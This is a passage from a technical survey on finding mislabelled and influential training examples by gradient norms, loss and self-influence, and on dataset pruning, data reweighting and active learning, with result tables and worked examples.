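The experiments used three detectors. Two flag the longest gradients, one by the gradient norm and the other by the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The third, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the gradients at random values of random entries. It treats a gradient as an outlier if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest, so it can also detect gradients with unusual directions.

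The argument is weakest where it drops the test gradient and the curvature from the influence formula, because this also removes the information about whether an example helps or harms the model. Even if every harmful example is an outlier, some outliers may be helpful. Chhabra and colleagues call the link between outliers and harm a hypothesis and test it by experiment.

Chhabra and colleagues first tested a neural network on an artificial dataset of 250 points, 20 of them mislabelled. The two length-based detectors classified 98% of the points correctly as mislabelled or not, and the isolation forest 96%. The nine other methods were right for only 82% or 90% of the points, less than the 92% they would have got by flagging nothing. When the flagged points were removed and the network retrained, accuracy on 100 test points rose from 90% to 96% with the isolation forest but fell to 87% with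 the length-based detectors, even though these had been better at finding the wrong labels. With so few test points, the difference may be partly luck.

The photograph experiments used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by paid workers, so the errors were human. CIFAR-10N comes in three versions, with about 9%, 17% and 40% wrong labels. Each experiment removed 5% of the training images and retrained the model. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. "Lowest label probability" means removing the images whose given labels the model gives the lowest probability, which is the same as removing those with the highest loss.

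| How they chose the removed images | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Lowest label probability | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| TracIn | 91.47 | 89.98 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
| Gradient norm | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| L1 norm | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

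Every method improved the model, so the images they removed were harmful as a group. After the 2,500 images with the largest gradient norms were removed from the cleanest version, the model made about 134 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images. The best gradient method beat the loss ranking in every column, but always by less than one percentage point, and the best detector varied by column. The isolation forest, the most elaborate of the three, was never the best. With 40% wrong labels, removing 5% of the images can eliminate at most an eighth of the wrong labels, so that column is a poor measure of how many each method could find.

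Chhabra and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four text classification tasks, kept the 70% of examples that each method ranked best, and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on them. Outlier Gradient Analysis led to the best test results on three tasks and tied on the fourth with a version of self-influence that took far longer to compute.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a chat model, on 900 prompts of ten types and tried to match new prompts to training prompts of the same type. Their method made no mistakes on any of three such datasets, while an existing approximation to influence functions made very few. This test had no wrong labels, and their method used the known type of every training prompt to build a separate detector for each type. The results show that gradients differ between types of task, but they don't show which prompts the model depends on.

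### Ranking by loss, and the mistakes people make

Gradient scores may beat a plain loss ranking by so little because they measure much the same thing. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes most detection methods as variations on one procedure, which is to train a model and then look for examples that do not fit the patterns it has learned. The loss, EL2N, GraNd and self-influence all measure this misfit.

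The loss has the same problem as the gradient norm when a network has memorized its training data. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoided it by fine-tuning a language model on one part of a dataset and ranking the examples in another part, which the model had not trained on, from highest to lowest loss.

Chong and colleagues compared flagging by loss with Confident Learning, a more complex method that adjusts the model's probabilities using estimates of how often each class is mislabelled. Confident Learning had flagged 1,310 film reviews in a standard dataset as wrongly labelled positive or negative. They asked five people to judge each review. A majority confirmed the original label for 769 reviews and agreed on a different label for 183. There was no majority for the other 358. If those 358 are also counted as errors, 41%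 of the flagged labels were wrong. When they flagged reviews by loss instead, the figure was 68%.

Much of that improvement came from replacing the simpler model that Confident Learning had used with a better one. Applying Confident Learning to the new model's probabilities barely changed the ranking.

Chong and colleagues also compared random label errors with real human ones, using tweets in which each word has a grammatical label such as "noun". Labels flipped at random had high losses, clearly separate from those of correct labels. When they instead planted mistakes that human annotators had actually made, many of the losses overlapped with those of correct labels. Even so, when 5% of the labels were such mistakes, checking the 10% of words with the highest loss found 88% of the mistakes.

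Systematic errors were much harder to find. In another version of the data, the majority vote of the paid workers disagreed with the experts on about 20% of the words. Checking the 41% of words with the highest loss found only 64% of these errors, while checking the same number of words at random would find about 41%. When many people make the same mistake on similar words, the model learns to make it too, so its loss on the wrong label is low. Gradient scores probably miss these errors as well, because a small prediction error tends to produce a small gradient.

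Random flips can also be hard to find if the data is difficult. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes scoring training examples by how much they contribute to mistakes on test data. On MNIST, one threshold caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, the scores for flipped and correct labels overlapped more.

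### Self-influence rankings on real text

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, asked whether self-influence is reliable enough for cleaning text datasets. They first trained the same model twice with a different batch size, data order and random initialization, and compared the 10% of examples with the highest self-influence in each run. In a question-answering model, 78% to 88% of these examples were the same, depending on the method and the layers it used. In a translation model, 41% to 65% were the same, compared with 10% expected by chance. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* had found an overlap of at most 33% for the influence of training examples on other examples. Self-influence is probably more stable because it doesn't depend on the angle between two different gradients.

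The rankings changed more when the model changed. Replacing the question-answering model with one three and a half times as large reduced the overlap to between 42% and 68%, and changing how the model attends to its input had a similar effect. Rankings from the last layers varied least across repeated runs but most across different models. A high self-influence score therefore partly reflects the model, so cleaning a dataset with a small model may remove the wrong examples for a large one.

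Bejan and colleagues then removed the examples with the highest self-influence and retrained the model. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and F1 measures how well an answer overlaps with the correct answer.

| Training data | Test data | Share kept | Result with all data | Result after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search questions | Same source | 90% | 64.0 F1 | 63.1 F1 |
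| Trivia questions | Same source | 90% | 80.2 F1 | 77.0 F1 |
| Google search questions | Trivia questions | 95% | 20.6 F1 | 23.5 F1 |
| Toxic comments | Same source | 95% | 92.6% accuracy | 93.2% accuracy |
| Toxic comments | Comments from another site | 90% | 95.3% accuracy | 95.4% accuracy |
| Web translations | News | 10% | 21.4 BLEU | 30.5 BLEU |

Filtering helped greatly with the web translations, where more than 90% of the sentence pairs were faulty. It also helped when a model trained on search questions had to answer trivia questions. It hurt performance when the training data was clean and came from the same source as the test data. Bejan and colleagues suggest that test data from the same source contains the same kinds of error, so a model that has learned those errors scores higher. They didn't compare filtering with removing random examples. The filtered results are also the best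 of three choices of layers, so the reported gains may be slightly too large.

The lowest scores don't mark the best data either. In a similar experiment with web translations, *Scaling Up Influence Functions* reports 30.8 BLEU for the 10% of sentence pairs with the lowest self-influence but only 19.6 for the lowest 1%. That 1% consisted of clean but very short text, such as "Statistics Switzerland".

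Bejan and colleagues shuffled 10% of the answers to the search questions. The top 30% of the ranking contained 94% of these planted errors, but the top 20% contained only 29%, perhaps because other kinds of outlier came first. The most worrying result for error detection came from 205 unaltered search questions that experts had checked. None of the answers that the experts had marked as wrong were in the top 20%, and most had low or middling scores. The sample is small, but it suggests that success with planted errors may not carry over to real ones.

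Bejan and colleagues got better results by using an algorithm to choose, during training, which part of the self-influence ranking to draw examples from. For toxic comments, this raised F1 from 67.4 to 70.6. Throughout training, the algorithm drew heavily on the tenth of examples with the highest self-influence, many of which a fixed filter would have removed.

### Wrong labels and removal effects

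Finding planted errors shows that a score can detect anomalies, but several results show that a method can be good at this and poor at measuring how the model would change without a flagged example, or the reverse. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates were useful for finding corrupted digits, although estimates of the same kind had almost no correlation with full retraining. With Ghorbani and Zou's spam filter, leaving out one email at a time measured removal effects directly but was hardly better than chance at finding the flipped labels.

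Wrong labels can do a lot of harm in total even when each one does very little. In the TracIn experiment, 5,000 wrong labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. That is 640 more errors on 10,000 test images, or about one for every eight wrong labels. Correcting all of them is worthwhile, but correcting any single one is very unlikely to change accuracy visibly.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) describes flipping 20% of the labels in several datasets, then training the finished model further with one example left out at a time. In at least one dataset, the measured effects of leaving out each example separated flipped from correct labels almost perfectly. Flipped labels can therefore have distinctive real effects, although this test, like influence functions, measures how a model changes after it has already learned from them.

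The other difficulty is that correct labels can also be anomalies. George and colleagues note that it is hard to define a wrong label. Suppose 99% of photographs with a certain blurred shape show crabs and 1% show lobsters. The label "lobster" is correct for that 1%, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from an error. If there are hundreds of similar photographs, an odd label is probably wrong. If there are only two or three and their labels disagree, one label may be wrong, or all the photographs may be rare but valid cases, which are often worth memorizing.

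Ghorbani and Zou came across a case like this in medical data. They valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham records had a clearly negative value. Age was the best predictor in the whole dataset, but in Nottingham, patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. The Nottingham records made the model worse at predicting for everyone else, even though their labels may all have been correct.

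## Pruning datasets by gradient norm

Chhabra and colleagues improved an image classifier by removing the training images with the largest gradient norms. Pruning by GraNd, the expected gradient norm early in training, instead keeps those images and discards the ones with small gradients. Both approaches can work, and which one does better depends largely on how many labels are wrong and how much data is left.

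### Keeping the high scorers

A pruning experiment has four steps:

1. Score every training example.
2. Keep a chosen fraction of them, usually those with the highest scores.
3. Train a new network on that fraction from a new random start.
4. Compare its test accuracy with that of networks trained on all the data and on a random subset of the same size.

The comparison with a random subset is essential, because many datasets are so repetitive that even careless pruning does little harm.

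*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* describes such experiments on three image datasets. The researchers averaged each score over ten networks. EL2N, the score based only on the prediction error, takes less compute. When they calculated it after a few epochs of training, they could use it to discard half of CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the remaining 25,000 images were slightly more accurate than those trained on all 50,000. On CIFAR-100, they could discard a quarter of the images with little or no loss of accuracy.

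Every network trained for the same number of steps, so those with half the images trained on each one twice as often. The experiments therefore measured how much data a network needs, and pruning saved no training time. Scoring the images adds to the training time, because training ten networks for 20 epochs each takes 200 epochs, as long as one full training run. Scoring can still be worthwhile if people reuse the scores, and scores from one network design worked just as well for pruning another design's training data.

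The main finding is that the 25,000 low-scoring images weren't needed as long as the other 25,000 stayed. Extreme outliers are a small part of the half the researchers kept, so this result doesn't show whether the outliers were useful.

### Dropping the very highest scorers

To test the outliers separately, the researchers ranked the CIFAR-10 images by EL2N and trained on slices containing 40% of the dataset, starting with the lowest-scoring slice and moving up. Accuracy rose until the slices began to include the top of the ranking. The best slice left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, or 1% of the dataset. The top-ranked images they inspected tended to be blurry, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. After they randomized 10% of the labels, the best slice left out more of the highest-scoring images.

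Because the slices were all the same size, leaving out the top 500 images meant including 500 less extreme ones. The result shows that the outliers were less useful than the images that replaced them, but not that they did harm. When the slices covered half the dataset, leaving out the top images no longer helped on clean data. The paper also warns against discarding high scorers without checking the effect on separate data, because some may be the only examples of a rare kind, and Feldman argued that such examples are worth memorizing.

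Fayyaz and colleagues found similar results with text. They fine-tuned BERT on the 70% of examples with the highest scores, then removed a few percent from the top. For sentence pairs, training on about 66% of the data gave the best result, better than training on all of it. For news topics, training on about 67% worked roughly as well as training on the full set. The highest-scoring sentence pairs were mostly noise. In one pair, somebody is very fortunate in the first sentence and very unfortunate in the second, yet the second is labelled as following from the first.

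When the researchers didn't remove the top scorers, the results depended on the dataset. For news topics, training on the high scorers worked better than training on a random subset, even when the subset was small. For sentence pairs, it worked worse until the researchers kept 60% of the data.

### Gradient norms measured before training

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* originally reported that GraNd worked even on untrained networks. Reviewers were sceptical, and the result turned out to come from a software bug. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, traced the bug and worked out what the scores measure before training.

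In a simple classifier like the one for lobsters and crabs, the gradient norm is the length of the list of prediction errors times the length of the input. Before training, the probabilities are close to equal. With ten classes, each is about 0.1, so the first factor is √(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²), or about 0.95, for every image, whether or not its label is correct. Only the length of the input still varies. For an image, this is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Researchers usually measure those values relative to the dataset's average, so a photograph much brighter or darker than most gets a high score.

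Deep networks are more complicated, but Kirsch found a strong rank correlation between input length and GraNd at initialization in three implementations of CIFAR-10 training. He also pruned the dataset in two of them. Choosing images by GraNd at initialization worked about as well as choosing them by input length, but neither beat random selection, and in one implementation GraNd at initialization did worse. GraNd scores computed after some training did work for pruning, about as well as EL2N.

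The bug was in a software library. To get the untrained network, the researchers' code requested checkpoint 0. The library treated zero the same as no number at all, so it loaded the latest checkpoint, which came from a trained network. The library's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but the researchers didn't know about it and didn't rerun their experiments. They later reproduced the original figures by running the old software on a cloud machine.

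GraNd at initialization is clearly an artifact. Measuring the score at a different time changes the ranking even though the images and the formula stay the same, and networks trained on images with high scores at initialization do no better than networks trained on random images. The training comparison was necessary because a large input can matter. In the five-point regression, (10,10) had the largest input and the largest removal effect.

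The corrected paper also tested three scores that ignore the labels, including one based only on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. None did significantly better than random selection, even after 20 epochs. So the useful part of GraNd seems to be the prediction error, which explains why GraNd can be replaced by EL2N.

### Plentiful and scarce data

Keeping the hardest examples works well only when there is enough data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) shows why for a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" perceptron tries to find the teacher's boundary from a pruned set of those points. Points near the boundary count as hard and points far from it as easy.

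Keeping the hardest points gave a lower error than random pruning when there were many examples per parameter. When there were few, it gave a higher error, and keeping the easiest points was best. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes is, while hard ones fix its exact position. A classifier trained on 20 photographs needs clear pictures of lobsters and crabs. After 20,000 photographs, another clear picture barely helps, and the remaining errors are on borderline cases.

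Sorscher and colleagues then pruned CIFAR-10 by EL2N and saw the same switch when they started from less data. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that, among rules that either keep or discard each example, the best one is a slight modification of keeping the hardest examples when the dataset is large relative to the number of input dimensions, and keeping the easiest when it is small.

The theory also predicts that errors in the ranking limit how much pruning can help. In practice the teacher's boundary is unknown, so the scores come from a briefly trained network whose boundary differs slightly from it. If the two boundaries are 10 degrees apart, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. On photographs of house numbers, pruning with EL2N scores from a network trained for 4 epochs reached a similar limit, while pruning with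 scores from 40 epochs did not.

On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues compared EL2N, memorization scores and several other measures. Most beat random pruning, but only a few matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset while keeping about 80% of the images. Memorization did best among the existing scores, but computing it takes thousands of training runs. The researchers also scored each image by its distance from the nearest cluster of similar images, which needs no labels and takes much less compute. This did about as well as memorization when at least 70–80% of the data was kept. Pruning with any of the scores made class sizes more unequal, which lowered accuracy, so the researchers rebalanced the classes in every subset.

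*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* reports that accuracy falls sharply at extreme levels of pruning and suggests that whole groups of ordinary images go missing from the training set. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable when 30% of the data or less is kept.

Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested pruning levels from none to almost the entire dataset, using EL2N and a score that counts how often a network forgets an example during training. They could remove about 40% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of MNIST with almost no loss of accuracy. But random pruning at those levels was only about two percentage points worse on CIFAR-10 and even closer on MNIST. When almost all the data was removed, random subsets worked best, and the lowest-scoring examples made a better training set than the highest-scoring ones.

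Freese and Theunissen conclude that an example's importance depends on which others are present. A clear photograph of a lobster is redundant among 500 similar ones, but it may be the most useful picture left after pruning removes the other 499. A ranking computed once, on the full dataset, can't account for this change in importance.

### Wrong labels reverse the ranking

The perceptron theory assumes that every label is correct. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) separates difficulty from correctness. It compares rules that select examples only by their distance from the decision boundary with rules that also check each label against a reliable source. GraNd and EL2N mix difficulty and correctness, because an easy photograph with a wrong label also produces a large error.

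Suppose 30% of the examples in a dataset are mislabeled and these have the highest gradient norms. Keeping the top half by gradient norm then gives a training set in which 60% of the labels are wrong, and keeping the top 30% leaves no correct labels. In a random subset of any size, about 30% of the labels would still be wrong.

Freese and Theunissen randomly changed 30% of the labels in their datasets, and pruning by either score made accuracy collapse. When they reversed the ranking and discarded the highest-scoring examples first, accuracy improved at first and then held up. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as an ideal ranking that removes all the mislabelled examples first.

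Most relabelled examples moved to the top of the ranking, while those with unchanged labels tended to keep their relative order. But relabelled examples that had already been near the top tended to move down. One likely reason is that some of them fit their new label better than their correct one. For example, a lobster that looks like a crab has a large error when labelled "lobster" and a small one when labelled "crab". Freese and Theunissen warn that their random label changes may overstate how well the reversed ranking would work, since real datasets have a wider range of problems.

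Someone with an unfamiliar dataset often doesn't know how many labels are wrong, and so can't tell which end of the ranking to discard. *Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring each training image on its agreement with validation data instead of on gradient size. The method records how the loss on each training image changes from one checkpoint to the next, then correlates those changes with the changes in average loss on separate validation images of the same class. The correlation ignores the overall size of the changes, much as a cosine ignores the length of a gradient.

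Atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images tend to get low agreement scores, so this method discards many images that GraNd would keep. On ImageNet, the 10% of images with the highest agreement made a much better training set than the 10% with the lowest. The method usually matched or beat the alternatives, including EL2N and random selection, across a wide range of subset sizes on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

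The results depended on the validation images. When Nagaraj and colleagues filled the validation set with highly memorized images from CIFAR-100, the selected subsets got worse at every size. The most reliable validation set contained typical and highly memorized images in the same proportions as the full data. Some unusual images therefore seem useful for deciding what to keep.

### Reweighting the text that trains a language model

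In web text, broken or out-of-place passages can play a similar role to wrong labels. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2023) scored passages by TracIn self-influence, which at a single checkpoint is the squared gradient norm, and used gradients from only two layers of the model to save time. Shuffling the words of a passage raised the average score in English, Hindi and Bengali. English text from a mismatched domain also scored higher than random English text.

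They then trained a multilingual model called mT5 on filtered web text and compared it with one trained on a random sample. The table gives both models' results on two tests, after further training on either English examples alone or English examples plus translations. TyDi QA is a set of questions in 11 languages, with answers scored by their overlap with the correct one. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

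| Web text used | TyDi QA, English only | TyDi QA, with translations | XNLI, English only | XNLI, with translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 49.1 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Highest scorers removed | 51.6 | 57.7 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Lowest scorers removed | 47.9 | 46.0 | 68.6 | 75.4 |

In all four cases, removing the passages with the largest gradients helped and removing those with the smallest hurt. The three other tests showed the same pattern. As a group, passages with large gradients were therefore less useful than average for this model, the reverse of the result of the pruning experiments on clean photographs.

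Filtering in this way means training two models, one to score the text and one to learn from it. Thakkar and colleagues therefore developed PRESENCE, which reweights the text during a single training run. It splits each training batch into four or eight groups of 128 passages, computes each group's self-influence, and uses that score to weight the group's gradient. For the first 100,000 of a million steps, groups with high scores count for more, on the theory that large gradients early in training come from new information. After that they count for less, because large gradients in a well-trained model often come from noise. Early on, a group one standard deviation above the mean gets about 7.4 times the weight of a group one standard deviation below it, and later the ratio is reversed.

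PRESENCE improved every reported result for both model sizes, but training took 30% longer. On one question-answering test, after further training on English alone, PRESENCE raised the smaller model's score from 72.9 to 74.1 and the larger model's from 64.2 to 77.8. The larger model's gain is hard to interpret because, without PRESENCE, it did worse than the smaller model. The method may have rescued a training run that had gone badly.

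The evidence for the two stages is also mixed. In shorter runs, Thakkar and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary training, with each stage alone and with the stages in the opposite order. The full method was best in three of six comparisons. Always giving less weight to high scorers was best in two, and ordinary training was best in one. Because the weights apply to groups of 128 passages, the results give little information about any single outlier.

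### Random selection at scale

Instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow requests by training it on example requests and answers. Developers often have millions of these examples and want to select the best. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested methods in which the model itself scores the examples. On two large collections, one of over a million examples and one of about 440,000, most of the methods did not clearly beat random selection, although they had done well on much smaller datasets.

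Diversity mattered more than the quality of individual examples. Choosing longer examples also gave steady gains, especially for a weaker model. Long passages tend to have large gradients, so a gradient-based score might select useful text for its length rather than its influence.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from the full 5.8 million. The table shows average results across the tasks. The last method, RDS+, selects examples whose internal representations in the model resemble those of sample questions from the task.

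| How they chose the examples | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle of the loss ranking | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The 10,000 examples with the highest loss are the top 5% of the smaller pool but the top 0.2% of the larger one. The more extreme the outliers, the worse they were as training data. The model trained on the highest-loss examples from the larger pool scored 6.1 on school mathematics problems, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on random examples.

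Ivison and colleagues also found that some methods beat random selection. RDS+ did so by almost ten points on the larger pool, and LESS, a gradient-based method that, like RDS+, uses sample questions, did so on the smaller one. Both choose examples for their relevance to a particular task, which a loss or a gradient norm doesn't measure. However, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found that selection strategies often failed to beat random selection consistently, and that selecting the data could cost more than training on all of it.

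The most likely reason random selection works well is coverage, meaning how well a subset represents all the kinds of example in the full dataset. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five difficulty scores, including one based on how much an example's gradients vary during training. They fine-tuned language models of seven and eight billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was competitive throughout and often performed best.

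To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues grouped the examples into clusters and compared each subset's distribution over the clusters with that of the full dataset. Subsets that matched the full dataset more closely tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in absolute value. Some of that correlation may come from subset size, because the calculation combines subsets ranging from 1% to 75% of the data, and larger subsets are both more representative and better for training. They acknowledge that they haven't established cause and effect.

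They also selected data for coverage directly, by taking one random example from each of many clusters. This did about as well as random selection on the three sets of questions, but better on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied collection. Trained on 5% of those examples, the model scored 62.6 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for all 50,000.

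Picking the hardest example from each cluster instead of a random one brought no improvement, and sometimes made results worse when the subset was small. When trained only on the 500 hardest examples, the ones it predicted worst, the model scored 11.5 on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 47.4 after training on 500 random examples.

None of these fine-tuning comparisons includes GraNd itself, and loss is the closest substitute.

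### From groups to single examples

Like any experiment that removes a group of examples, a pruning experiment can be a poor guide to what each example does. In the five-point regression, the two points with the largest gradient norms are (1,4), which is the typing error, and (10,10). A line fitted to just those two has a slope of 1.030, almost the same as the 1.026 from all five. By the usual standard, the pruning would count as a success and the other 60% of the data as redundant.

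But removing the typing error from that pair changes the slope to 1, while removing (10,10) changes it to 4. The pruning experiment doesn't show this difference, or that one of the two labels is wrong. It also doesn't show that the discarded points were worthless, since any one of them alone would give the correct slope of 1.

Accuracy barely changed without the 25,000 discarded CIFAR-10 images, but that doesn't show that each image has little effect.

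A more direct check is to compare EL2N with memorization scores, which do measure the effect of removing single examples. Sorscher and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet, but *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* compares the two scores for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images and finds no apparent relation.

The 1,015 images came from Feldman and Zhang, who probably selected them because a test image depended on each one. If so, all of them had memorization scores of at least 0.25, and a correlation that holds across a whole dataset can disappear within such a narrow range. EL2N may therefore separate typical images from memorized ones without showing which memorized images the network depends on most.

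## Active learning and examples that models cannot learn

GraNd and EL2N compare the model's prediction with the label, but active learning has to choose examples before they have labels. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) describes the key idea of active learning as reaching greater accuracy with fewer labels by letting the learning algorithm choose its data.

In active learning, researchers usually start by training a model on a small labelled set, called the seed set. They score every example in a large unlabelled pool, have people label the highest-scoring ones, retrain the model and repeat. The scoring rule, or acquisition function, is worth using only if the model ends up more accurate than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

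### Gradients from guessed labels

Expected gradient length (EGL) averages an example's gradient norm over all possible labels, using the model's own probabilities as weights:

EGL = sum over labels of (predicted probability of the label) × (gradient norm with that label).

*A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) traces the method to a 2007 paper by Settles and colleagues. *Active Learning for Speech Recognition* (2016) motivates the method with the idea that an example is informative if it changes the parameters a lot.

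BADGE, a method by Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, computes just one gradient per example, as if the model's most probable label were correct. It uses only the parameters of the last layer. For any label y, the squared norm of that gradient is

‖g‖² = (sum over classes of p² + 1 − 2p_y) × ‖z‖²,

where p is the predicted probability of each class, p_y is the probability of label y, and z is the list of signals entering the last layer. The label affects only the term −2p_y, so the most probable label gives the shortest gradient. Whatever label the annotator chooses, the true gradient will be at least as long as the one BADGE used.

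With two classes, both scores measure uncertainty. If the lobster and crab classifier gives "lobster" a probability of p, the gradient norm is (1 − p)‖x‖ with the label "lobster" and p‖x‖ with the label "crab", where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. EGL is therefore 2p(1 − p)‖x‖, and the norm of BADGE's gradient is the smaller of (1 − p)‖x‖ and p‖x‖. Ash and colleagues' formula gives each class its own parameters, which multiplies every gradient norm by √2. The table uses a photograph with measurements 1 and 2.

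| Probability of "lobster" | Norm if labelled "lobster" | Norm if labelled "crab" | EGL | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 2.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Both scores are highest when the model is undecided, but they also grow as the input measurements get larger. A photograph with measurements 10 and 20 would have an EGL of 2.12 at a probability of 0.95, almost twice that of the undecided case in the table.

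The last row shows why neither method can detect a label error in advance. If an annotator types "crab" by mistake, the gradient norm will be 2.12, the largest in the table, but the photograph's EGL before labelling is the lowest. Active learning therefore tends to skip the typical photographs on which a random typing error would stand out most. It selects ambiguous ones, which people mislabel more often, so the chosen examples may well contain a disproportionate number of human errors.

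A high expected gradient length (EGL) doesn't guarantee that a label will be useful. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that EGL, computed with squared norms, gives an approximate upper bound on how much a label can be expected to reveal about the model's parameters. A small EGL therefore implies a small information gain.

*Boosting Active Learning via Improving Test Performance* (2021) reports that selecting images by expected gradient norm reduced their gradient norms. In one test on CIFAR-10, 2,488 of the 2,500 images selected in the first round had a smaller norm in the next round, and 2,255 did in the sixth. This is weak evidence that the labels were useful, because a network can also reduce an image's gradient norm by memorizing a useless label.

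BADGE is also designed to avoid choosing many similar examples at once. After a random first choice, it picks each further example with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already chosen. If the first choice has gradient (3,0), an example with gradient (0,3) is 1,800 times as likely to be chosen next as one with gradient (3,0.1), although their norms are almost equal.

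Ash and colleagues compared seven selection methods, including random choice, in 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size, and BADGE did best overall. A simpler method, which selects the examples with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes, did about as well with batches of 100 or 1,000 examples but worse with batches of 10,000. Much of BADGE's advantage therefore seems to come from the variety of the gradients' directions rather than from their length.

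### Visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested whether active learning reduces the number of labelled questions that this task needs. They compared eight acquisition methods, counting random choice as one:

- **Random choice.**
- **Least confidence and entropy.** These pick questions on which the model's probabilities are most uncertain.
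- **Monte Carlo dropout entropy and BALD.** These run the network ten times with different random parts switched off. The first uses the average uncertainty, and the second looks for disagreement between runs.
- **Three versions of Core-Set.** These pick questions unlike those already labelled, judging by the text, the image or both.

The five models were two logistic regressions with different image features, the neural networks LSTM-CNN and BUTD, and LXMERT, a larger network pretrained on images and text. The two full datasets were VQA-2, with a pool of 400,000 questions and 3,130 possible answers, and GQA, with 900,000 questions and 1,842 answers. Karamcheti and colleagues also built two small datasets from VQA-2, one about sports and one about food, to test whether the large number of answers was the problem. Each had 4,000 to 5,000 questions and only 20 possible answers.

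All the questions already had answers, but the researchers hid each answer until a method selected its question. The seed set ranged from 5% to 50% of the pool, and each round added another 10%.

Active learning performed about the same as random selection or worse in nearly every case. The main exception was least confidence with the LSTM-CNN on the two small datasets, but this model's results also varied most between training runs. On VQA-2, the methods did relatively better when they started with half the pool, but none beat random selection, and labelling the other half raised accuracy by only 2%. Core-Set results are missing for LXMERT and for parts of the GQA experiment because the method took too much compute to run.

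### Dataset maps

To find out why active learning failed, Karamcheti and colleagues used dataset maps, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, had introduced a year earlier. A map records the probability that a model gives to an example's correct label after each epoch and plots two numbers:

- confidence = the average of these probabilities
- variability = their standard deviation

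Suppose the probabilities for three photographs over four epochs are as follows.

| Photograph | Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lobster | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Lobster half hidden by clutter | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Lobster labelled "crab" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues call these easy-to-learn, ambiguous and hard-to-learn. The "correct" label here is the one in the dataset, so a mislabelled example has low confidence if the model keeps predicting the right label. In the language datasets they mapped, hard-to-learn examples were often label errors. The coordinates were fairly stable, with an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs with different random seeds.

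Examples on which a model has low confidence can still be useful for training. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on parts of WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model has to choose the right word or name for a blank. Training on the most ambiguous third gave an accuracy of 78.7%, and the hardest third gave 77.9%. A random third gave 73.3%, and the full dataset gave 79.7%. WinoGrande has relatively few examples in the hard-to-learn corner of its map, perhaps because people checked its labels carefully, so its hardest third probably includes many examples the model can learn.

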